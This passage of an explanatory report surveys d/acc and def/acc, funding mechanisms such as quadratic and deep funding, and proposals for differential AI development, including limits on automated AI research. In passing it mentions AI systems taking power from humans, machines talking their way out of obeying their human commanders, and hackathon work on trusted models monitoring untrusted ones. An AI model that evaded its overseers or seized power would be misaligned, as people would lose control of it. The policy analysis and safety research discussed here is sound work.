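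**Cyber defence.** Reasonable people readily agree that someone who breaks into a digital wallet is the attacker. Keeping attackers out without spying on everyone else is harder. Many websites fight spam and abuse by requiring people to log in or by blocking services that hide a user's location, which also shuts out people who want privacy.

Buterin prefers *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose an online vote is open only to citizens of one country. A passport's chip holds data that the government has digitally signed, and a voter's phone can prove that it has such data without sending it. The phone can also calculate a code from the passport and the name of the vote. The same passport always gives the same code for that vote, so the organisers can reject a second attempt without learning who made it.

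Zupass, an application that uses such proofs, had hundreds of users at Zuzalu, a 2023 gathering in Montenegro, and later handled tickets for thousands of people at an Ethereum conference. The passport example still relies on a central authority, however. The technology limits what a government learns about voters, but the government still decides who can vote. It could issue passports to citizens who do not exist or refuse them to its critics.

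**Information defence.** In disputes over misleading claims, people often disagree about who is attacking whom, and one side's correction may look like propaganda to the other. Buterin admires Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that lets users attach corrections to posts. It favours notes that people across the political spectrum find helpful, even if other notes are more popular.

For example, suppose 80 users from one political camp and 20 from another rate two notes. The first note gets 70 approvals, all from the larger camp. The second gets 50, with 40 from the larger camp and 10 from the smaller one. A simple vote count would choose the first note, but only the second has support from half of each camp. The real system has to estimate people's viewpoints from their past ratings, which is harder.

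Requiring agreement between camps protects a minority from being outvoted, but that agreement does not make a note true. A correct note will not appear if one camp refuses to accept it. Buterin regards information defence as more collective than cyber defence because an individual can use a secure phone, but judging contested claims takes a large and varied group.

Scams fall somewhere in between. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, automatically blocks sites in a database of known scams. Most people would agree with most entries, but whoever maintains the database has some power to block honest sites. Buterin also admits to stretching the word "defence" by including tools such as pol.is, which helps groups find points of agreement and may involve no attacker at all.

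### Dropping one component at a time

In the 2025 essay, Buterin explains why he wants defence, decentralisation and acceleration together by considering what is left when one is missing.

*Acceleration without defence* is a decentralised version of e/acc. Buterin says some of its supporters call themselves d/acc but describe their focus as "OFFENSE". Spreading technology widely may stop one faction from ruling everyone else. But if attack remains easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and then staying in charge permanently. Having many owners of AI also doesn't prevent AI systems from taking power from humans as a whole.

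His experience with Ethereum makes him doubt that a balance between many AIs would last. Ethereum developers try to keep any single program from running more than half of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. If AI systems can improve themselves, the strongest might pull ahead before anyone could restore the balance.

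*Defence without decentralisation* relies on a powerful authority to keep people safe. Buterin quotes an extreme version from Bostrom's 2019 paper on vulnerable worlds, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to check. He objects that the authority may itself be the source of the danger, citing covid, which may have come from government-funded research. He also says that the World Health Organization failed for years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that coercive distancing rules and vaccine mandates caused a lasting political backlash.

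The origin of covid remains disputed. The other complaints are enough to show that central bodies can make serious mistakes, but not that a decentralised response would have gone better. Governments also bought most of the vaccines that people received, and it is hard to see who else would have paid for them so quickly.

*Defence without acceleration* means slowing technological progress or economic growth. Buterin thinks this would sacrifice far too much, for the reasons he gave in 2023. He also thinks it would be unstable, because whoever secretly kept advancing would get ahead. He grants that restraint can work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons.

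The test explains well what Buterin dislikes about the alternatives, but it assumes that his three aims are compatible, and sometimes they are not. In his imaginary pandemic, any modern medical facility can produce a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks. The same spread of equipment and skill might help someone make a pathogen.

Buterin allows exceptions to decentralisation. He tells libertarians that d/acc can accept government intervention now, at least where cultural pressure fails, to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later. In his 2025 essay, he also supports legal liability for harm from AI and, if that proves too weak, a way to pause much of the world's AI computing.

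### From surviving to thriving

Buterin's 2023 essay was mainly about keeping people safe. In 2025 he added an axis to his chart of defensive technologies, running from "survive" to "thrive", because he thought people also needed a vision of what to do with their safety. He observes that the same research often serves both purposes. Openwater, for instance, is developing small, cheap medical imaging tools that could help treat tiny blood clots and cancers, and might also help connect brains to computers. Solar panels provide electricity when the grid fails and supply clean power the rest of the time.

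This overlap makes protection easier to fund, since people will buy something that is already useful without waiting for a disaster. It also makes d/acc harder to define. Almost any promising invention helps somebody thrive, so a developer could use the wider chart to justify work that does little for defence.

Buterin's plans for AI belong mostly on the "thrive" side. He asked people which depiction of a future with superintelligence they would like to live in. By far the most common answer was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which humans live long, comfortable lives while machines called Minds run everything. Buterin found this unappealing because the humans are effectively pets. In the *Star Trek* alternative, ordinary humans command far cleverer machines. He thinks this would not last, because the machines would know more than their commanders and could probably talk their way out of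 obeying.

Buterin's own path has three stages. For now, developers would avoid highly autonomous agents and build AI as a tool for people. Most image generators do all the work after a person enters a request, but he would prefer an artist and a program to take turns improving a draft. Next, people and machines would exchange information faster, through virtual reality, sensors that read electrical signals from muscles, and eventually brain-computer interfaces. In the last stage, superintelligence would be a close combination of machines and people, who might by then have enhanced their brains or uploaded their minds.

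He argues that this could be safer because people would take part in each decision and leave less of the high-level planning to AI. It also gives developers something profitable to build, whereas AI safety campaigners mostly tell them to stop.

Buterin's case against *Star Trek* also applies to the early stages of his own path. He says that civilisations in which humans insist on control would lose out to those in which humans play a smaller role. A company whose staff review every step would have the same disadvantage against a rival with autonomous agents. Faster connections between people and computers would not help much. Suppose that a program takes one second to propose a step, a person takes thirty seconds to think about it, and passing messages back and forth takes another two. A perfect brain-computer interface would cut the total only from 33 seconds to 31, because most of the delay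 is thinking time. Enhanced brains might remove that delay, but they would have to become available before autonomous systems took over the work.

### What Buterin takes from DTD and what he adds

Buterin takes from DTD the aim of deliberately favouring technologies that reduce the harm from other technologies. He cites the 2022 preprint by Sandbrink and colleagues, and he tells effective altruists that d/acc is a "re-branding" of their idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

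Buterin's condition about power changes which technologies qualify. Bostrom's priorities in 2002 included surveillance, which in most forms would fail Buterin's test even if it prevented many attacks. Bostrom was also willing to treat weapons research differently if a responsible country was doing it. Buterin is uneasy about such exceptions. American weapons were helping to defend Ukraine in 2023, but he points out that being enthusiastic about military technology in general means betting that the dominant power will be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future.

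DTD began as advice for policymakers, whereas Buterin mainly wants to persuade people who build things. He tries to find common ground with almost all of them, describing d/acc to supporters of e/acc as a more selective kind of e/acc, and to public health advocates as a long-term vision for their own work. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, credits him with combining many ideas that people often think are in tension. This broad appeal makes it easy for people to adopt only the parts they like, and many who took up "defensive acceleration" left out decentralisation.

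### Programmes and companies

Balvi is the funder closest to Buterin's full version, and it grew out of a windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu in 2021. It funds ambitious projects to detect, prevent and treat covid and other airborne diseases, and requires them to be open source. It has supported vaccines, very cheap rapid tests, air monitoring and research on far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in a room. Buterin says several grantees have built successful businesses on open-source work, but he does not give their revenues or estimate how many infections they have prevented.

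The movement also has its own events. Buterin (2024) gave a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision*, at a one-day d/acc summit at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, in November 2024. The themes included biological defence, physical resilience, longevity and decentralised AI. He later judged the day a success because specialists took a real interest in one another's fields, which is encouraging, although he was assessing an event he had hosted. d/acc Day (2025), the group that runs the series, held another in Buenos Aires in November 2025. It included talks on open chip design and clean air, and Buterin chaired a panel on the difficulties of building hardware in the open.

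Programmes that use the label *def/acc* generally keep the demand for defence but drop the demand for decentralisation. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) announced a programme at Entrepreneurs First, a London investor that backs people before they have a company. He recommends Buterin's essay and defines def/acc as building technology to protect people from the biggest threats they face. His definition does not mention decentralisation, and he does not require the technology to be open source. He wanted founders to work on questions including what tools governments will need against terrorists with powerful cyber capabilities, and how to preserve human agency in a world of powerful AI. The second question is closer to Buterin's concerns.

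Clifford calls better defensive technology "close to a free lunch" and suggests better missile defence would have given a book about nuclear war a happy ending. Missile defence is a poor example because only a state could operate it and, like Reagan's missile shield, it might make a first strike more tempting.

Entrepreneurs First offered the same terms as on its other programmes. Founders received living expenses for 12 weeks, after which it could invest $125,000 for 8% of the company, valuing it at about $1.56 million. Another $125,000 would convert into shares later, on terms at least as good as those of the next investors. If they valued the company at $5 million, the second payment would buy a further 2.5%. An investor on these terms needs a few companies to grow very large, which is harder for a company that gives away its designs.

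Microsoft offered start-ups in the group up to $350,000 in credits for its Azure cloud service. Its announcement lists democratic values, open institutions and human agency among the programme's aims, but the headline calls Azure the "exclusive cloud partner". Relying on one company's computers would be an odd choice for start-ups committed to decentralisation.

The programme's results are hard to judge. Prince and Josh, two interns at Entrepreneurs First, wrote in 2025 that the programme had created companies building defensive technologies, but they did not name any. Clifford, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, says that companies built at Entrepreneurs First are worth over $16 billion. That figure covers all its programmes, and he does not say how much comes from def/acc.

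The interns also organised a 12-hour hackathon in which about a dozen teams competed for £2,000 in prizes. Projects had to contribute to AI safety or security and be able to grow into a business that venture capitalists would fund. Prince and Josh argue that such start-ups can attract far more money and talent than charities can, though they concede that it is hard to keep the profit motive aligned with safety. The funding requirement would exclude even a useful project if nobody would pay for it.

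A larger hackathon followed in November 2025. *def/acc hackathon* (2025) invited more than 70 people to London and advertised over 1,000 participants worldwide. BlueDot Impact, which ran the event, recorded 156 attendees in San Francisco. Suggested projects included screening orders for synthetic DNA, using trusted AI models to monitor untrusted ones, and rewriting old software in safer programming languages. The organisers offered $10,000 in prizes and a trip to a week-long incubator in London. One local event, *AI Security Hackathon* (2025), asked for open-source prototypes, so some def/acc work does meet Buterin's standard of openness.

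Other work under the same label protects concentrated power. In BlueDot Impact and Apart Research's *HackTalk with Zainab Majid*, the organisers warned that thieves might steal an advanced AI model's trained parameters. Preventing such theft could keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but it would also preserve the position of the company that owned the model. Majid works at Asymmetric Security, which uses AI to investigate cyberattacks. It raised $4.2 million in its first funding round, according to RegTech Analyst's *Asymmetric Security emerges from stealth with $4.2m*. Its investors included Halcyon Ventures, whose sister organisation Halcyon Futures sponsored the hackathons. The funding shows that investors will back this kind of defence, at least when companies under attack will pay for it.

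Biological defence may need fast, coordinated deployment more than new inventions. MATS's *Geoff Ralston, Charlie Petty*, a profile of two mentors on a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a plan based on the premise that most of the necessary technologies already exist. The plan includes warning systems, better air in buildings and checks on who is ordering synthetic DNA. The checks only work if nearly every supplier carries them out, so they need more central coordination than air filters do.

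### Paying for protection that nobody owns

Open protective technology is often a *public good*: people benefit from it whether or not they pay. If a company publishes its vaccine recipe, competitors can make the vaccine without paying for the research. Buterin accepts that d/acc makes this problem worse, because removing central points of control also removes many of the usual ways to charge customers. He says the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, are proprietary. This makes them harder for the public to trust, and it encourages people to think about which team will win an industry instead of whether the protection will come in time.

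His answer is to fund public goods without letting a central planner choose the winners. One method is *quadratic funding*, which adds money from a shared pool to people's donations and rewards projects with many donors. To find a project's total, the organisers take the square root of each donation, add the roots together and square the result:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the total is 100², or $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. If one person gives $100, the total is only $100. Organisers scale the amounts down if the pool is too small. The formula works only if each donor is a separate person, since someone with $100 could otherwise open 100 accounts and collect the larger sum. This gives Ethereum's developers a practical reason to want private proofs of identity.

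Buterin acknowledges that quadratic funding can turn into a popularity contest. Projects put a lot of effort into campaigning, and applications that people see every day do better than the obscure software those applications rely on. Optimism, another blockchain project, asks a smaller group of experts to reward work after it has proved useful. This reduces the need to campaign but gives an advantage to people who know the experts.

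His most recent proposal, *deep funding*, tries to avoid both problems by asking jurors to compare how much two projects contributed to a particular result. This is easier than judging overall value, which people do badly. In a well-known study, participants said they would pay roughly $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

Suppose that $100,000 is available for an air-testing device, and jurors decide that its sensor design contributed three times as much as its software. The sensor's designers would receive $75,000 and the programmers $25,000. If half of the software's value came from a free library maintained by someone else, $12,500 of the programmers' share would go to that person. There would be far too many comparisons for jurors to make them all, so they would judge a random sample. Anyone could submit an AI model to fill in the rest, and the models that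 best matched the jurors' answers would have the most influence on the result.

This should help little-known maintainers. It is less clear that deep funding would favour protection over other useful work, because jurors can see what a popular application does but cannot see that a pandemic was prevented. Deep funding also depends on somebody else to provide the money it divides. Open Source For You's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Puts $45M Into Open Source Privacy* describes Buterin's plan to spend 16,384 ether, Ethereum's currency, on privacy and open, verifiable hardware and software over several years. This is a large sum for a neglected field, but it makes a movement that aims to spread power depend heavily on one person's fortune.

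Larger institutions could contribute more. Renaissance Philanthropy cites an estimate that fewer than 200 people worldwide work full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens. It has invited proposals for biological defence, including "market-shaping", which can mean promising to buy a product before anyone has developed it, so that a company can recover its costs even if the design is open. Governments could make such promises on a much larger scale than Buterin can, but their officials would then decide which defences to buy.

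## Differential AI development: choose which AI capabilities come first

The effects of an AI model are harder to predict than those of pandemic masks, because one model can summarise medical research, write software and answer questions about dangerous viruses. People may want some of these abilities as soon as possible and others as late as possible, and deciding when the whole model should arrive does little to separate them. Differential AI development therefore applies DTD to individual capabilities and applications. A *capability* is something that an AI system can do, such as predicting election results. An *application* is a product that uses a capability, such as a forecasting service for a foreign ministry.

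### Limiting some capabilities and encouraging others

MacAskill published his note on 26 January 2026 as part of Forethought's *International AGI Project Series*, which considers whether governments should jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He describes the note as work in progress and says he is uncertain whether the proposal is technically feasible.

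Earlier proposals for an international project, including MacAskill's own, usually put all of the most advanced AI development inside it. Companies outside the project could then build neither the most dangerous systems nor the most helpful ones. MacAskill would rather restrict only a few capabilities. He would limit language models that can explain how to make biological weapons, permit AI for cancer screening, and encourage AI for forecasting.

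MacAskill worries most about AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Once AI can do all of this work, each generation could help build the next one faster. For example, say the performance of the best systems takes twelve months to double at first. Ten doublings would take ten years at a steady pace, but less than four if each took three-quarters as long as the one before, and the last would take less than a month. Chip shortages or slow experiments could interrupt this acceleration, but the example shows why MacAskill expects so little time to respond. He thinks AI could quickly go from easy to very hard to control, and that a company or country with a small lead could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals.

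Under his proposal, the international project would have a monopoly on a training run only if it met both parts of a test:

1. The run uses more than a set amount of computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic steps of arithmetic.
2. It aims to produce AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research and engineering or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

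MacAskill leaves the threshold open. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the threshold were 10²⁶, this run would fall well below it, and the company could train the model for any purpose.

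| Training run | Above the threshold? | Dangerous aim? | Only the project may do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model for automating AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large model for policy advice | Yes | No | No |
| Small model for designing viruses | No | Yes | No |
| Small model for cancer screening | No | No | No |

A computing threshold would miss a small virus-design model, because a specialised model may need much less computing than a general one. Governments would have to control it in some other way. The threshold makes more sense for AI research, where the leading systems are very expensive to train.

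MacAskill offers two ways to apply the test. Under the first, companies would need permission for every training run above the threshold, and would get it if they were trustworthy, accepted oversight and agreed not to try to improve the automation of AI R&D. Under the second, they could train without permission, but it would be illegal to make a system above the threshold that meaningfully improved this automation. He considers the first more restrictive and the second riskier. A company can't be sure what a model can do until after training, so under the second system it might break the law by accident.

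MacAskill thinks either system could be enforceable because only a handful of companies can afford such large runs. The project could audit a model's capabilities at regular intervals during training, or place its own supervisors inside the company. Breaking the rules would not be worth the risk for the company, since an audit or a whistleblower might expose it and the penalties could include jail or a ban on training more models. It could still make large profits from AI that cannot do AI R&D. He compares the rule to laws against financial fraud, which work even though legislators cannot list every form of fraud in advance.

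### Artificial wisdom

MacAskill would encourage capabilities that help governments, companies and the public respond to rapid change, which he calls "artificial wisdom". They include forecasting which AI capabilities are coming, comparing possible policies, and reasoning about ethical problems such as whether digital minds can have experiences. He also wants AI that finds trades or treaties that benefit every side, and AI tutors that keep decision-makers up to date. Ideally, AI would far exceed people in these areas, as it already does in chess and Go, before anyone had more general or more dangerous systems.

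Governments could pay for this work by giving companies grants or subsidies, offering prizes, building the systems within the international project, or making an *advance market commitment*, which is a promise to buy access to an AI system if somebody develops one with specified capabilities. If the work fails, the government loses the money it gave as a grant, but with a prize or an advance commitment the company bears the loss. Prizes and advance commitments therefore suit a government that knows what it wants but not who can build it. Officials then need a reliable test of success, and MacAskill suggests technical benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for measuring what a model can do.

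MacAskill expects companies to accept this plan more readily than a general ban because they could continue advanced research and sell the results. Countries outside the project would also get useful AI, so they would have less reason to race to build their own. He accepts that allowing more AI development might increase the danger a little, but thinks the benefits could well be worth it.

His companion proposal, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, gives the project a larger role. With at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, its leaders could ban particularly dangerous uses and speed up uses that have less commercial or military value. The monopoly would also give them a great deal of control over what everyone else could do with AI. The narrowly targeted restrictions in the note are closer to Buterin's ideal, though they still rely on a powerful central body to decide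 which capabilities are dangerous.

### Bringing particular tools forward

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) focuses on building helpful applications rather than on restrictions. It sorts the most promising applications into three classes.

*Epistemic applications* help people understand what is happening and what they could do about it. They include forecasting systems, fact-checkers and tools for thinking through philosophical questions. In a conversation with Fin Moorhouse, who hosts Forethought's podcast, Vaintrob suggests a program that grades pundits' statements and publishes their track records.

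*Coordination-enabling applications* help people reach agreements and keep them. For example, each party to a negotiation could give its preferences to an AI delegate. The delegates could consider far more proposals than people have time for and bring back the best for approval. AI could also help to verify a treaty. An AI inspector might examine the work in a rival's data centre, report only whether the work broke the agreement, and then erase everything else it had learned. Both sides would need to trust the inspector and be able to check that it had erased the information, which would be difficult with present technology.

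*Risk-targeted applications* deal with particular dangers. They could automate AI safety research, protect computer systems against theft or detect new pathogens early. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that automation could make some practically impossible safety problems solvable with enough computing power.

Some of these tools could do harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that better coordination might help a small group take power and keep it. Tools for making binding commitments could also make threats more credible, or commit humanity to choices it later regrets. So an application in a helpful class can still need careful design.

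They identify four main ways to bring an application forward:

- *Data and grading.* Developers can collect examples of good work for an AI system to learn from, and devise ways to score its answers.
- *Scaffolding.* This is software around a model that lets it use tools or break a task into steps. Developers can combine it with further training on a particular task.
- *Computing.* Campaigners can persuade companies and governments to give important applications more computing power. This matters more as AI does more of the research.
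- *Adoption.* Developers can make a product easier to use, protect its users' privacy and prepare institutions to adopt it.

Good data for forecasting can be hard to find. A developer can't fairly test a model on last year's election if the model's training text already contains the result. Vaintrob suggests collecting dated records of obscure events, perhaps in a small city. The developer could then ask the model to predict events it was unlikely to have read about.

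She repeatedly says she worries about adoption. A government gains nothing from having an excellent forecasting system a year early if it distrusts the system or its security rules forbid using it. Better software for ministers' advisers might do more good than a better model.

*Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes its proposal as similar to def/acc but focused on AI and existential risk. The proposal covers only part of differential AI development, which also includes favouring safer *paradigms*, or general ways of building AI. For example, developers might prefer agents made from language models and scaffolding to agents trained as a single system, because people can more easily inspect how the separate parts work together. Shifting development to a safer paradigm could affect many later applications, but competing with the methods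 that wealthy companies prefer would be very expensive. A small group can more easily build an application on its own.

### How much a few months could matter

The authors think that bringing an important application forward by a few weeks or months could be enough if a protective capability then arrives before the danger it protects against. They do not expect to bring one forward by decades.

The value of a small speed-up depends on how much risk people face during the months it saves. Suppose AI makes a new kind of attack possible in two years and the defence follows two months later. At the 2% yearly risk in the earlier illustration, deploying the defence two months sooner would prevent a 0.3% chance of catastrophe. If the risk were 2% a month, it would prevent a chance of about 4%. A small speed-up is therefore most valuable during an unusually dangerous period, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt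 expect rapid AI progress to create one. The application also has to be in use by then, and they point out that a capability helps only if people have time to build the systems that depend on it.

General progress in AI might make all this work unnecessary. Moorhouse raises this objection with Vaintrob, citing the *bitter lesson*, the observation that general methods that use more computing tend to outperform researchers' specialised ones. A team could spend a year building a negotiation tool, only for the next general model to negotiate better without it. Investors might also fund the tool anyway, in which case money from people who care about safety would only displace theirs.

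Vaintrob agrees that most gains will eventually disappear, but thinks a temporary improvement between two generations of models could still be valuable. It may also lead to lasting improvements. An early forecasting tool, for instance, might generate data for training a better one or speed up research on forecasting itself. She also thinks useful products often arrive months after models become capable of supporting them, because AI companies have more opportunities than they have people to pursue them.

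The same lead matters more when progress is faster. If the performance of AI tools doubles every year, a tool that is three months ahead is about 19% better than it would otherwise be. If performance doubles every three months, the same lead makes it twice as good. Investors may also take a year or two to respond to a gap in the market, which would be a long time when AI is improving this quickly.

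This reply works well for tools that people can use straight away. A company's security team might install a better program for finding software flaws on the day it comes out. But treaty negotiators could easily spend more than three months deciding whether to trust a new tool, and by then the next general model would have arrived. The faster AI improves, the stronger the case for working on data, trust and privacy, which can carry over to later models, rather than on scaffolding for a model that will soon be out of date. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend datasets over scaffolding that works with only one model, for much the same reason.

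They think perhaps 30% of people who work on existential risk should already make this their focus, but they give no example of an application that anyone has brought forward in this way. Their argument supports trying several such projects more strongly than it supports any particular share of the field.

### What markets leave out

Investors cannot displace charitable or public money from work they would never fund. Fist, Burga and Hwang's *Preparing for Launch* (2025), an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that companies will neglect some of the most beneficial uses of AI. This is partly because many of these uses are public goods, like the open vaccine designs Buterin wants to fund, and others need a large investment with a high chance of failure. The essay's examples include AI that automatically checks whether scientific results hold up, research on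 medicines that nobody can patent, and basic neuroscience with no immediate product.

Commercial demand is stronger for some of MacAskill's helpful capabilities than for others. Banks and insurers will pay for better forecasts, and companies would like help negotiating mergers. Very few customers need tools for verifying arms treaties. Public money would probably make more difference if it went to verification, or to versions of forecasting tools that meet governments' security needs.

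Fist and colleagues also expect AI to improve fastest in fields where a computer can process most of the existing knowledge, people can quickly check solutions, and new results are easy to deploy. The result is a *jagged frontier*, with AI far ahead in some fields and behind in others. Programming meets all three conditions, but particle physics doesn't, because researchers have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

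On these criteria, the default order is worrying. Much AI research is writing code and running experiments that produce a score, so AI may learn to do it early. Nobody can score a long-range political forecast until the outcome is known, and people may never agree on the right answer to an ethical question. Automated AI research, the capability MacAskill most wants to delay, could easily arrive before several that he wants first. This strengthens the case for deliberate action, but it also means that the helpful capabilities may be harder to produce than his comparison with chess and Go suggests.

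Governments can change some of these conditions. Fist and colleagues recommend giving researchers access to scientific data that agencies and universities now keep on their own drives. They also warn against acting too early. Proving mathematically that all critical infrastructure software is secure would be extremely expensive today, but AI may soon make this affordable. In the meantime, officials could reform the slow purchasing rules that would otherwise delay its use.

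Their main criticism of DTD is that it considers the risks of new technologies but not the benefits. They cite grantmaker Jacob Trefethen's list of medical technologies that people could build but probably won't have within five years, including a tuberculosis vaccine for adults. Together these would save around 3.6 million lives a year, so delaying them all by a month would mean about 300,000 more deaths. AI could not prevent all of those deaths, since new medicines also need trials, approval and delivery, but even a fraction of them would be a serious loss.

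The criticism applies more to Sandbrink and colleagues, who define their approach by its effects on risk, than to Bostrom, whose definition favours beneficial technologies in general. It also raises a choice that MacAskill leaves open. He would permit AI for cancer screening but give special encouragement only to tools that reduce the risks of AI, while Fist and colleagues would also speed up medical research that markets neglect. A government with a limited budget would have to choose between fighting diseases that already kill people and reducing a danger whose size is much less certain.

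### Whether capabilities can be separated

All these plans assume that developers can improve one capability without improving all the others. This is clearly possible for some narrow systems, such as a program trained only to play Go, which cannot design a computer chip. General models are a harder case, and many of the tools MacAskill wants seem to require general ability. An AI adviser on economic policy, for example, has to understand economics, politics, statistics and human behavior.

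Forecasting AI progress is even closer to the capability he wants to restrict. A system that could reliably predict which research ideas will lead to better AI would be very useful to a company deciding what to try next. Automating safety research creates the same problem. Studying the inside of a neural network often requires writing training code and running experiments, which ordinary AI research also involves. A strict ban on AI R&D automation could therefore prevent one of the applications that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt most want to accelerate.

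They acknowledge that progress in one area of automated research may spill over into others. They advise comparing the benefit of having an application sooner with the harm of speeding up AI in general. They expect a negotiation tool, for example, to have very little effect on general progress because it is far from the core of AI research. This is sensible, but people who disagree about how bad faster AI progress would be will reach different answers on safety research, where the spillover is largest.

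In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether scores on safety benchmarks mostly reflected general capability. They put models' scores on 12 knowledge and reasoning benchmarks on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the single combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models, so they used a model's score on it as a measure of general capability.

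Next, they ranked the models by general capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. When there are no ties, this measure, called Spearman's correlation, is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Imagine that five models come first to fifth in general capability. On a safety benchmark, the first two swap places and so do the last two. Four models then have a difference of 1, so the sum of the squared differences is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. A safety score that close to general capability contains little separate information about safety.

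The correlation with general capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which language models grade the answers to 80 questions, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The general benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The two supposed measures of alignment therefore tracked general capability about as closely as ordinary capability tests did. Ren and colleagues use *safetywashing* to mean presenting general improvements as progress on safety.

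These results are weaker evidence against separability than they may appear. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether people like an answer, and people prefer correct and competent answers. A test of whether a model deceives its users might give a different result. A correlation across existing models also doesn't rule out improving safety without improving general capability, and Ren and colleagues cite earlier methods that made models more robust without necessarily making them more capable. Their experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. Their method is still useful, especially because they found it hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would be independent of general capability.

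Testing whether scores on a benchmark rise and fall with general capability would be particularly useful before officials announce a prize or advance market commitment. If a government promised $100 million for a high score on a forecasting benchmark, a company might win by training a larger general model, and the government would have paid to accelerate AI as a whole. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt similarly recommend measures that encourage as little spillover as possible, though they think some is acceptable if the target capability gains more.

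The restricted capability is also difficult to define. A commenter on MacAskill's note asked where anyone could draw a clear line around AI that can meaningfully do AI R&D. A model that corrects a programmer's errors helps with AI research a little, and one that designs and runs its own experiments helps a great deal, but there are many degrees of help between the two. This limits the comparison with fraud, because a court in a fraud case usually has to decide whether somebody deceived another person for gain, whereas here it would have to decide how much a model may help with AI research.

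Even a clear limit might fail once a company released a permitted model. MacAskill worries that other people could *fine-tune* it (train it further on a smaller set of data) until it gained a prohibited capability. Vaintrob cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that better prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning could improve performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more computing in the original training would. She presents this as good news for people who want to build helpful tools cheaply, but the same techniques could also help somebody automate AI research. At the low end of that range, the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP model from the earlier example would perform like one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the imagined threshold of 10²⁶.

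Computing power used after training causes a similar problem. Tillman (2026) describes how models can perform better by using more computing power when they answer a question, chiefly by producing long chains of reasoning. He thinks this has probably contributed to faster progress in general capability. A threshold based only on the computing power used in training would not capture this effect, so regulators would also need to test what a model can do when it runs with a lot of computing power.

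### Restricting a capability already in use

Anthropic's figures on its own research suggest that the restricted capability is no longer hypothetical. In September 2026 the company published a prototype index of how much of its AI R&D its model Claude does. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

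According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders cannot easily check. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds that there is no standard method for such measurements, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The exact percentage is uncertain, but a rise from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months is hard to dismiss if Anthropic measured both months the same way.

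The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real figure could be higher because Claude also helps with much of the rest, or lower because people still have to supervise it. Anthropic claimed in its August risk report that its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) attributes part of the difference between share and speed to human code review, which became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

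However, AI can have a substantial effect without full automation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that an earlier Anthropic risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all the work. METR also points out that surveys of this kind tend to produce poorly calibrated answers. A rule that applied only at AL5 could come too late, but one that applied at AL3 would cover most of what Anthropic's researchers already do.

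MacAskill published his note when Claude led almost none of this work. A ban on AI that meaningfully automates AI R&D would now disrupt routine work at at least one leading company. Governments could prohibit only further improvements, as his second system would, but they would then need a measure of the current level that regulators could apply to every company. Anthropic's prototype is a start, though a company should not be the only judge of whether its own models exceed a legal limit.

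The commercial incentives also look stronger than MacAskill suggested. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounted for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Many customers who have no interest in building AI value a model that is good at programming. If a restriction on AI R&D also made models worse at programming, companies would lose sales to these customers as well as a tool for their own researchers, giving them more reason to resist or evade the restriction.

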